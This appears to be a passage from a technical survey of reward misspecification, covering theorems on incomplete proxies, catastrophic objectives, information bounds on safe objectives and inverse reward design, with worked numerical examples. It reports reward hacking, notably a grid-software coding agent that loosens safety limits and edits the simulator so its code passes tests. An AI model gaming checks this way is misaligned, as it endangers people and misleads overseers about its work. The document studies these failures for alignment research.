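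Human workers also fill gaps in their contracts. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over because its reward doesn't include vases. A person paid by the box will walk around it, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either, because they know they might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel guilty. In a shorter version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) doubt that outside penalties such as damages would transfer easily to AI. They think an AI might have an equivalent of guilt, in the form of a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong. It would have to predict this anew in each situation, since nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

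Today's language models are somewhere between the employee and the pure reward maximiser, because training can give them some of the designer's aims as well as a drive to score well. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model such an agent as dividing a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work. If w is the true importance of a quality and r is its weight in the evaluation, the agent gives it a weight of

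λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)w if not

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they would ideally, and that the overall result is always worse than the ideal.

Suppose that three qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 12 units of effort. Ideally, it would spend 4 on each, for a total quality of 6. If the evaluation measures two of them with the correct weights and λ is 0.5, the agent spends 5.3 on each measured quality and 1.3 on the third, and the total falls to 5.8. The agent still spends some effort on the third quality because it gives that quality some weight and because returns diminish on the other two. As λ approaches 1, effort on the unmeasured quality approaches zero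 and the total falls to 4.9.

### Attributes that share a budget

An agent can do much more harm if it gives no weight to what its objective omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes each state s of the world by a list of L numerical attributes. The true utility U(s) serves as the true reward and increases with every attribute. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C(s) is the resources used minus those available. C also increases with every attribute, so all attributes draw on the same resources. Each attribute has a lower bound.

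The designer can include only some of the attributes in the proxy, which increases with each included attribute and ignores the rest. The agent then changes the world step by step, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path the agent takes.

For example, suppose an agent runs a factory and divides a budget of 6 among output, product quality and the cleanliness of a river. The river's score is 0 if the factory spends nothing on it and negative if the factory dumps waste there, which saves money. An attribute with score s adds 1 − 2⁻ˢ to true utility. The first unit of each attribute is worth 0.5, the second 0.25 and so on, while scores of −1, −2 and −3 are worth −1, −3 and −7.

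The designer's proxy scores output and quality correctly but omits the river. The factory initially spends most of its budget on the river, and the agent moves money from the river to output and quality in equal amounts.

| Output | Quality | River | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 1.88 | −1.13 |
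| 5 | 5 | −4 | 1.94 | −13.06 |

The second row is the best possible state, but the agent continues past it because the proxy is still rising. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.06 and lowers true utility by 12.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. If the river were above its minimum cleanliness, the agent could raise the proxy by dumping more waste and using the savings to increase output, so it would not have settled.

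The size of the loss depends on how low the river's score can fall. If it can't fall below 0, the agent stops at the third row, where true utility is slightly lower than at the start. If it can fall to −10, true utility ends at about −1,021.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. For every utility level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. This condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any u, however low, the agent will end up with a utility of u or less if that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

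### Which assumptions do the work

The agent keeps harming the river even as it gains less and less from extra output, because the proxy counts the harm as zero and so any gain outweighs it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use these diminishing returns to guarantee the harm. Their condition holds if, among other things, the value of spending one more unit of budget on an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

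An incomplete proxy can be harmless when there are no diminishing returns. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, a budget of x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y. An agent that maximises only y also maximises true utility, because a unit of budget always adds more utility when allocated to y. If the proxy included only x instead, every transfer from y to x would reduce true utility.

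Competition for resources matters more. Because C increases with every attribute, making the river dirtier always frees resources. If the factory needed clean river water to make its product, dumping waste would eventually reduce output, and the agent would protect the river to keep the proxy high.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example doesn't fully meet this assumption. A company's recommender system trades off ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The company's stated objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting value. The same happens when the objective includes any other pair.

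With a constraint on the attributes' squares, however, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them, so the agent stops at zero. If the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, they end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Their total falls from 16 to about 14.1, well short of the best possible total of 20, but the loss is limited, unlike in the theorem.

Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee harm unless the lower bounds happen to be low. Neth also considers it too strong, because no utility function with a worst possible value can satisfy it, yet a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

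Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. An agent that fully optimises the proxy must then make things worse. The factory with a lower bound of 0 for the river meets the condition, because the starting state has a true utility of 1.94 and the best state without any spending on the river has 1.75. If the factory had started by spending its whole budget on the river, true utility would have started at only 0.98, and the agent would have increased it despite the omission.

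The Actual Balance condition nearly assumes the conclusion it is used to prove. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that attributes left out of the objective end up at their minimum, and the condition adds only that this outcome is worse than the starting state. But it is still useful in practice, because designers can ask of each attribute they have left out whether the best feasible world with the minimum of that attribute would be worse than the present one.

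These results all describe an agent that optimises without limit. They don't show how soon the harm begins, and an agent too weak to optimise past the second row of the table would have done only good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting an agent's optimising power for this reason.

### Revising the proxy

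Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, which they then combine. One is to make the agent keep every unnamed attribute unchanged. If the proxy scores the named attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But this rules out improvements that require moving resources between named and unnamed attributes. With the river fixed at 4, the factory can't exceed its starting utility of 1.94. It is also hard to tell an agent to keep many attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

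The other remedy is to revise the proxy. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and either gives the agent a new proxy or switches the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the agent could ruin the river for a tiny gain in output before the designer can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces unnamed attributes only as much as it needs to in order to improve the named ones.

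The designer then has to choose which attributes to name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the extra utility from spending a little more of the budget on it. They prove that if the designer names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, then close enough to the current state, any efficient improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. At the factory's starting point, the sensitivities of output and quality are both 0.35 and the river's is 0.04, so the designer should name output and quality, as before. The difference is that the designer now has to check again before the agent passes the second row, where all three sensitivities are 0.17, and switch it off there.

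The guarantee can stop holding before the agent reaches the best state. If the designer could name only one attribute at a time, output and quality would tie as the most valuable attributes at the start. An agent told to increase output might take the money from quality, which is just as valuable, so the designer would have no safe proxy to give it.

Combining the two remedies solves this problem. The designer names the most and least sensitive attributes, has the agent balance them while everything else stays fixed, and repeats. In the factory example, the agent first balances output against the river with quality fixed, which raises true utility from 1.94 to 2.15. Balancing quality against the river then raises it to 2.23, and balancing output against quality raises it to 2.24. Under additional assumptions about the shapes of U and C, this process always converges to the best state, which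 has a true utility of 2.25 in this example.

But to follow this procedure, the designer has to know how much each attribute contributes to true utility in every state the agent reaches. Neth points out that a designer who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. The procedure suits a designer who can measure everything but can't put it all into one objective, and it doesn't help if the river's cleanliness can't be measured.

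Neth suggests a less demanding version, in which the designer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse. When they get worse, the designer stops the agent and tries to write a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since the agent might do harm immediately. Harm may also show up late, or things may get worse for some other reason, such as a natural disaster. Both versions assume that the agent will let the designer switch it off or change its objective.

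### Naming everything but weighing it wrongly

An objective can include everything people value and still get the trade-offs wrong. Neth notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out this case, which Cross and colleagues analyse. Their agent's objective increases with every attribute people care about, but may not weigh the attributes as people do. They call an objective catastrophic to level η if pursuing it with unlimited optimising power brings the expected true utility down to η or below, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

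Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. When the set of feasible states is bounded, an objective that includes every attribute and is catastrophic to level η exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

An agent whose objective increases with every attribute will always end up on the frontier, because anywhere else it could improve one attribute without worsening another. But it could end up anywhere on the frontier, since for each point there, Cross and colleagues construct such an objective with its maximum at that point alone. In their example, a restaurant's agent chooses how much to spend on ingredients, and its objective increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such objectives would lead it to serve as many meals as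 possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

Suppose the factory's objective is now 2 × output + quality + river, and no score can fall below 0. The agent spends the whole budget on output, because a unit of budget always adds twice as much to the objective there as elsewhere. True utility is then 0.98, lower than the 1.75 that resulted from leaving the river out. If the river's score can fall to −10, the agent dumps as much waste as it can, and true utility falls to about −1,022.

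Diminishing returns in the objective protect an attribute as long as the objective gives it some weight. If the designer still doubles the weight of output but uses the correct curve, so that each attribute contributes 1 − 2⁻ˢ before weighting, the agent allocates 2.67 to output and 1.67 to each of the others. True utility is then 2.21, almost the maximum, however low the river's bound is. Cross and colleagues' theorem allows objectives of any increasing shape, including ones with no diminishing returns, so it covers much worse mistakes than a wrong weight.

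In the worst case, which Cross and colleagues call simply catastrophic, the agent brings about the worst feasible state. For a fully named objective, this requires an oddly shaped set of feasible states, which they illustrate with a rhombus that slopes from top left to bottom right. For example, suppose states are described by the amounts of two attributes, (x, y), and the corners are (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4). If true utility is x + 3y, the best state is (0, 10), worth 30, and the worst is (10, 0), worth 10. An agent that swaps the weights and maximises 3x + y will choose (10, 0).

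This works because (10, 0) has the most x and the least y of any feasible state. No feasible state is better in both respects, so the agent may choose it, and none is worse in both respects, so it can be the worst state by people's standards. In most real situations, an agent can do badly on everything at once. The factory could waste its whole budget, which would be worse than spending it all on output. Cross and colleagues call shapes like the rhombus possible but not very natural.

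Some shapes of the feasible set also make wrong trade-offs harmless. If the feasible states form a rectangle, the attributes don't compete, and any objective that increases with both leads to the same corner.

### Bad objectives that pass a test

Cross and colleagues also consider designers who test whether the agent's values agree with people's, instead of listing attributes. In their finite framework, the world has a fixed number of possible states, each with a value between 0 and 1. The agent passes if its values differ from people's in at most a set fraction of the states. They prove that if people consider no state perfect, a single disagreement is enough for catastrophe.

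One example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is right about 75% of the settings and will cause a crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a test would have to allow less than one error in a million to exclude every such agent.

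The outlook is better if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic objective then has to undervalue all of them and overvalue a terrible one. If 10 out of 100 states are perfect and people don't value all the others equally, the objective must be wrong about at least 11 states.

In the continuous framework, the states are points in a cube, and small disagreements about their value don't count. However strict the test, some catastrophic objective passes it. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a spike to people's values at the state people consider worst. The spike is so thin that the test will almost never sample it, but an agent with unlimited optimising power will find it. The reward model that overrated the waiting room in the previous section failed similarly.

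A less thorough optimiser would usually miss the spike. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilisers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of their options instead of taking the best one. If one option in 1,000 is disastrous but looks the best, a maximiser will always choose it, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% will choose it 1% of the time.

These theorems show that catastrophic objectives can pass the tests, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked objective is unnatural, and that they expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to suit people well. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible objective. Training seems to favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

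More ordinary mistakes can also have severe effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an objective that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, M, but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. The designer mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for each step at the intermediate goal. If the stay in the ordinary state lasts 100 steps and earns nothing, pursuing the real goal earns only about M/100 per step, so the agent never leaves the intermediate goal.

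## How much information a safe objective needs

Cross and colleagues' theorems concern which objectives are possible. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy instead study how an agent would do on average. They calculate how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. This second version of the complexity account measures complexity in bits instead of counting omitted attributes.

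### What the designer has to convey

In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's model, the agent chooses a policy π, and the environment ρ gives the probability ρ(o | π) that this policy leads to outcome o. An outcome can be as detailed as a record of everything the agent later observes. The true reward r*(o) lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, so they call it consequentialist. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. With a consequentialist reward, a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the agent is free to use any method.

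The agent maximises a proxy r̂ and knows the true environment, so it knows what each policy leads to. The designer writes the proxy without this knowledge. Formally, r̂ is independent of the environment given r*.

Mutual information measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward:

I(r*; r̂) = E[ log₂( P(r*, r̂) / (P(r*) · P(r̂)) ) ]

Suppose the true reward is equally likely to be any of eight functions. A proxy that identifies the true reward contains 3 bits of information about it, one that narrows it down to two functions contains 2 bits, and one picked at random contains none.

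Mutual information sets a minimum on how much the designer has to communicate. If the agent builds its proxy from a message of k bits, k can't be less than I(r*; r̂), because processing a message can't add information about r*. (If the length of the message can vary with the designer's preferences, its average length can be slightly lower, by about 21 bits when the minimum is a million.) The message can be code, a written constitution or a set of human choices between answers. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit.

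### Untrained agents and arbitrary goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses the idea of an uninformed policy to define what counts as safe. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network has an uninformed policy, and will probably just fall over. The highest average true reward that any uninformed policy can get is called the contemporary value, V₀, because it represents the designer's situation before deploying any AI.

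An uninformed reward function also contains no information about either, but a fully capable agent pursues it. If the robot were superintelligent and maximised the output of an untrained network, it might rearrange the world into something nobody would want. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward from pursuing an uninformed reward function, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The model assumes that V̄ is at least 0. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀.

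The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but could suffer a catastrophic blackout. An agent that submitted random code would do little damage, since nobody would accept its changes. A rule against altering the simulator would prevent only one kind of failure, and there are far too many others for anyone to list.

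### The theorem

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over possible environments. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the average true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where d(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b.

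The theorem's two main assumptions are that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that knowing what the agent can bring about gives no information about which outcomes are good.

For a threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed level (V̄ + σ̄/2) of 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, multiplying by a million gives 2.3 million bits.

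The divergence reflects the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The other factor, 1/p, arises because the agent may be unable to bring about the outcome the designer identified. The designer then needs a second choice, a third and so on. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will have to go through a million of them on average. The objective therefore has to include fallbacks for every environment the agent might be in.

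### Why the bits multiply

The paper first proves the theorem for a simple case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the rest. Each policy leads to one attainable outcome, and 90% of policies lead to safe ones. This is possible even though only 1% of attainable outcomes are safe, because there are infinitely many policies and infinitely many attainable outcomes.

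We can imagine a lottery that decides which outcomes are attainable. Each outcome gets a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then one label is drawn, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent learns which label was drawn, but the designer has to write the proxy before the draw.

If a label wins, the agent will choose the outcome with that label that scores highest on the proxy. There are a million of these top-scoring outcomes, one for each label, so the agent's average true reward is the fraction of them that are safe. If the proxy contained no information, 1% of them would be safe. Raising the probability that a single one is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the rewards of the outcomes with that label. Because all the rewards are independent, those bits give no information about outcomes with other labels, so the designer needs at least another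 2.33 bits for each additional label.

The designer can't use fewer bits by concentrating on some of the labels. Making one label certain to be safe takes log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. Doing this for just under half the labels and ignoring the rest also brings the average to 50%, but it takes an average of 3.3 bits per label instead of 2.33. For this step, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which applies because the divergence is convex.

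An agent that picked a policy at random would be safe 90% of the time without any information from the designer. The designer needs to supply the 2.3 million bits only to make it safe for the agent to maximise a fixed reward over outcomes. The paper suggests updating the proxy while the agent works, through feedback from the designer or questions from the agent, but the theorem doesn't cover this. In the lottery, a designer who could wait for the draw would need to describe only the outcomes with one label, so it is unclear whether the factor of a million reflects complex values or ignorance of the environment.

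### From kilobytes to terabytes

The 2.3 million bits in the example come to about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. If the information came only from choices between pairs of answers, the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices. Collecting them would take a lot of human labour but is not impossible. The text used to train language models also contains information about what people want, and it is millions of times longer than a short novel.

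Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest much larger numbers. They say that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The total would be far more information than any designer could provide.

A requirement of terabytes is hard to derive from the theorem. Its first factor depends on how many bits it takes to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe that outcome in full. If one outcome in 100 is safe, 6.6 bits are enough on average, however long the descriptions are. A terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, would be necessary only if no more than about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. This might be true of arbitrary strings of data, since almost all of them are noise. But the theorem also requires the uninformed level to be extremely close to zero.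 If the true reward from pursuing arbitrary goals has a standard deviation of 0.01, the first factor can't exceed 2.8 bits at a threshold of 0.5.

Low attainability can make the information requirement enormous much more easily. Suppose each outcome includes the results of 62 coin flips that the agent can neither predict nor influence. No single outcome can then have an attainability above 1 in 2⁶², or about 1 in 4.6 quintillion. Even with a first factor of 2.33 bits, the theorem requires more than a million terabytes.

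This bound is an artefact of treating the outcomes' rewards as independent of one another. A designer who doesn't care about the coins values all 2⁶² versions of an outcome equally and can describe them all at once. But under the theorem's assumptions, learning that one version is safe gives no information about the others, so the designer would have to deal with each one separately.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

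The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second theorem that relaxes the assumption. The theorem divides the outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and different cells have independent rewards. The bound is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring about some outcome in that cell.

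If every cell contains all 2⁶² versions of the coin flips, the coins no longer make any cell harder to reach. If the agent can reliably reach at least one cell, the bound falls from a million terabytes to 2.33 bits.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy nevertheless expect the second factor to stay large. They argue that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the environment is deterministic and either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. A cell is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, and the bound doesn't change.

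Whether this is realistic depends on why outcomes are unattainable. If cheap fusion power turns out to be impossible, every outcome that includes it is unattainable, and grouping those outcomes together doesn't help. Grouping does help when outcomes differ only in the coin flips, because exactly one sequence of flips will occur. If a cell contains a million outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can attain at least one of them 63% of the time. The bound is then 3.7 bits instead of 2.3 million.

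The bound also depends only on the most attainable cell. Many agents could reliably leave the world roughly as it is. If the outcomes in which they do so form one cell, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits. Specifying a safe objective might still take far more, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but the theorem would no longer be evidence that the amount is prohibitive.

### What a weak agent can do with a poor proxy

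A proxy with too little information to be safe for a fully capable agent can still be useful to a weaker one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models the weaker agent as choosing a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ picks at random from the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimisation pressure. This is similar to the leash that developers put on language models. In the solution, each policy's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e raised to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward.

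For example, suppose an agent has a million policies and nobody knows in advance what each one does. Of these, 499,500 lead to outcome A, worth 1, and 499,500 lead to outcome B, worth 0.6. The other 1,000 each lead to a different exotic outcome, worth 0. The proxy scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, which is the right order, but it gives the exotic outcomes meaningless scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

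| λ | A | B | Exotic | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | 0.2% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.8% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 70% | 9% | 21% | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.00 |

At low pressure, the agent shifts from B to A, and the exotic outcomes are too rare to matter. At high pressure, it seeks out the highest-scoring outcome, which is exotic.

The paper proves that this early gain is available as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy containing no more than that, and a level of pressure above zero, with which the agent does better than V₀. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus random noise. As the pressure rises from zero, the true value initially increases at a positive rate, equal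 to η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies.

The designer can't determine from this how much pressure to apply. In the example, λ = 10 is helpful and λ = 20 is harmful. The theorem also guarantees only that some proxy works, so a particular low-information proxy might do harm at any pressure.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the question of how far to optimise. In their model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability q. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and limits the KL divergence from the starting policy to K. On average, the true reward can then rise by at most

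σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2qM) } )

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2qM of these are relevant to the prompt. The developer has no information about any other answers, so the gain can't exceed the gain from picking the best of those 2qM.

With 300,000 comparisons and q = 0.01, the gain is at most 4.2σ, and allowing a divergence above 8.7 can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data would raise it only to 4.7σ. The formula also includes something like the attainability factor, since a gain of 2σ takes at least 3.2/q comparisons. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being relevant, the developer needs at least 3.2 million comparisons.

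Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern on language models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A curve with the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. In their theoretical model, however, an answer picked without information is on average as good as one from the starting policy, so pursuing an arbitrary goal does no harm. The model therefore shares the March paper's assumption of independent rewards, but lacks the gap between V₀ and V̄ that makes poor proxies catastrophic.

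A limit on KL divergence can also fail to restrain an agent when extreme proxy scores are too common, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains. Suppose the starting model has a 1/x³ chance of producing an answer that scores above x. It then produces an answer that scores above 10 billion once in 10³⁰ attempts. Raising the total probability of such answers to 0.1% would raise the average score by at least 10 million, but the KL divergence would be only 0.06. The average score can therefore grow without bound under a fixed KL limit. The paper recommends using Rényi divergence instead, which penalises such large increases in probability more heavily. Goldilocks' law avoids this problem by assuming a finite number of policies and outcomes.

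### What makes performance catastrophic

In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues replaced the reference values in their March paper with two new ones for judging an agent's performance. Both are defined over trajectories, or sequences of states. The baseline value V∅ is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected true reward of a trajectory unrelated to what people want. Formally, that trajectory is independent of the true reward and comes from the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

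For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

At η = 0, this covers anything no better than the baseline. At η = 1, it covers only performance as bad as the orthogonal value, meaning the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary trajectory. Cross and colleagues' η is instead a fixed level of value, which can be as low as the value of the worst feasible outcome. Marklund and colleagues object that a malicious agent would aim for the worst outcome, while most researchers worry about an agent that does harm in pursuit of something else.

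These values are averages over a probability distribution on the designer's preferences. The preferences are treated as random because designers, who presumably know what they want, don't know in advance which program would capture it. This specification uncertainty differs from empirical uncertainty, which is ignorance of facts about the world. Both can affect what the designer believes about the environment, but in this model only specification uncertainty affects the true reward.

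The March paper treated the true reward as random because the agent doesn't know it. Marklund and colleagues now prefer that the randomness represent the designer's uncertainty, or a third party's, because the agent's beliefs are part of its design. If those beliefs were also used to evaluate the agent, a badly designed agent could be judged by its own bad assumptions.

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. The reward is close to 1 near a randomly chosen best square, close to −1 near a randomly chosen worst square, and close to 0 far from both. People have already improved the state, so it usually starts within about ten steps of the best square. If nobody deploys the agent, the state moves one step closer to the best square 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the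 starting state and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a square chosen without regard to people's preferences is as likely to be near the worst square as near the best.

Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that left the state unchanged would earn 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic even though nothing has got worse. The definition counts missed progress the same way as destruction, so a high η doesn't always mean the agent has done damage.

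The grid is too abstract to show whether a fall to the orthogonal value would be a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues also discuss the video game Minecraft, in which players build structures out of blocks. Suppose a person has spent a long time building a city in a world with a billion cells and 440 types of block, and an AI agent joins to help. Filling every cell at random takes only 12 characters of Python, and the result would almost certainly contain no city. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that a program this short could describe neither a city worth having nor anything the designer especially hates, such as a city of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is thus far below the baseline but far above the worst case. This depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the ideal city has the shortest description, but Marklund and colleagues consider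 such languages pathological.

They also explain why they gave up their earlier reference value, which was roughly what a fully competent agent would achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. Whether that outcome is catastrophic depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. If even a very capable agent could change little, pursuing an arbitrary goal would leave things close to the baseline, and slightly worse performance would count as catastrophic. The orthogonal value doesn't depend on what any agent can do.

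The November paper doesn't restate the information theorems in these terms, but the lottery example is easy to restate. Any outcome chosen without regard to the designer's preferences has a 1% chance of being safe, so the orthogonal value is 0.01, the same as the old reference value. If the baseline is 0.9, the value of a random policy, then the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an η of 0.45. A fully capable agent given an objective with fewer than 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward would then be at least 0.45-catastrophic.

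## Treating the stated objective as evidence of what was meant

In most of the models so far, the agent takes its stated objective at face value. It could instead treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, and infer the true reward using what it knows about how the designer chose that objective.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target and expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths. Her reward function makes it hurry and keep off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which she never thought about, and it may drive straight into the lava if it maximises her reward function literally.

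Alice chose her reward function because it worked in the environment she had in mind, which the paper calls the training environment. That environment had grass but no lava, so her choice is good evidence about how she values grass and no evidence about how she values lava.

In the formal version, a reward function is a list of weights w, one for each kind of terrain, and a route earns the sum of the weights of the squares it crosses. Let φ(v) be the number of squares of each kind that the robot would cross in the training environment if it pursued the reward function v. Alice's true weights are w*. She is more likely to write a proxy w̃ if the resulting route is good by her true weights:

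P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

The normalising term is Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ(v)), where the sum runs over every reward function v that she could have written. This is noisy-rational choice again, with reward functions as the options. The robot observes w̃ and inverts the choice with Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

Suppose the training yard has two routes to the target, one over six dirt squares and the other over four grass squares. The robot knows that a dirt square is worth −1. A grass square is worth either −1 or −3, and a lava square either −1 or −10, which makes four possible true rewards. The robot considers them equally likely and assumes that Alice chose her proxy from the same four with β = 1. She wrote −3 for grass and −1 for lava.

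In the yard, a robot following this proxy drives along the dirt and earns a true reward of −6. If the proxy had assigned −1 to grass, the robot would have driven over the grass and earned a true reward of −12 if grass is really worth −3, and −4 if it is worth −1.

| True grass | True lava | Prior | Chance that Alice writes this proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 25% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
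| −3 | −10 | 25% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| −1 | −10 | 25% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

The robot is now 89% sure that grass is worth −3, but it still gives each value for lava a 50% chance. This update comes entirely from the normalising term. The dirt route contains no grass, so it is worth −6 under all four reward functions, and the numerator is the same for each. If grass were worth −1, Alice could have got −4 by writing a different proxy, so the fact that she didn't is evidence against that value.

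The robot then plans with this posterior. Suppose its new surroundings offer a short route over two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour over eight squares of dirt. Under the proxy, the short route is worth −3 and the detour −8, so a robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the posterior crosses it too, because lava is then worth −5.5 and the short route −7.5, which is still better than the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior and have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The short route is worth −12 in its worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

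The same caution makes the robot pass up unexpected rewards, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the unfamiliar square could be worth either −10 or +50, the short route would be worth 18 on average, and the robot would still avoid it.

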